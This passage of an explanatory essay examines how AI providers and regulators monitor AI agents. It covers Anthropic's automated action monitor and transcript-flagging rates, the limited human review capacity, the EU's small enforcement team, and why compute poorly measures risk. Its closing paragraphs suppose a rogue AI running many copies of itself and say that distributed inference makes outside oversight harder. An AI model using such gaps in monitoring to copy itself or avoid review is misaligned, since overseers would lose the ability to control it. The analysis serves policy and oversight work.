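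Nobody employs that many people, so providers use automated systems to monitor AI. At Anthropic, an online monitor checks every action by the research and engineering agents before it happens. In August it blocked one action in 47,000, or a little over 21,000 in total. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That is close to the 0.1% in the example, although Anthropic's rate includes real problems as well as false alarms. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint reported that further automated review reduces these to about 50 for people to review.

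People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. They can manage fifty a week even if each takes hours to read, but the other 99,950 flagged transcripts depend on the automated review being right. Anthropic hasn't said how often that review dismisses a transcript that a person would have escalated, which matters more than the number of flags.

Regulators have far fewer people to check flags. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, including with fines. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 36 did nothing but read flags, at 200 each per day, they would get through 7,200 a day, less than 1% of the daily total in the example. The unit has other work to do, so regulators will have to rely on providers' own measurements.

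### The same compute, different stakes

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a use is. Among ordinary requests, those that use the most compute are often harmless, and some of the most dangerous use very little. A short video takes about 124 watt-hours, while a few paragraphs of instructions for making a poison take about one second of an H100's time. One agent task takes about 150 watt-hours, as much as 440 short chat answers. Those answers could be recipes and summaries, and the agent could be sorting photographs or deleting a company's records.

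The severity of a failure depends mainly on what the system can affect. An agent that can send payments can do more damage than one that can only read files, even if both use the same number of tokens. A firm that gives its agents permission to make payments increases the damage a failure could do without using any more compute.

Compute and exposure also grow at different rates. Suppose agent actions double in a year while better chips and software cut the compute per action by 30%. Compute rises 1.4-fold, but there are twice as many chances for something to go wrong. Compute can also grow faster than exposure. If a developer makes its model reason five times as long before each action, compute rises about fivefold while the number of actions stays the same, and the extra reasoning may prevent some mistakes.

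The strongest argument for measuring compute is that the available chips limit how many copies of an AI system can run. Even a rogue system could not run a million copies of itself without enough chips, and large numbers of chips need buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. This limit applies to customers, internal research and automated programs alike, while the number of users does not limit how many copies can run.

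Even this advantage may shrink, because providers can spread inference across many smaller sites, while training a big model works best with the chips in one place. Ord expects this to make it harder for governments to follow frontier AI by watching the largest data centres, and to weaken the effect of export controls and of rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers. The world's total supply of chips would still limit how many copies could run, but outsiders would find it harder to tell who was running them.
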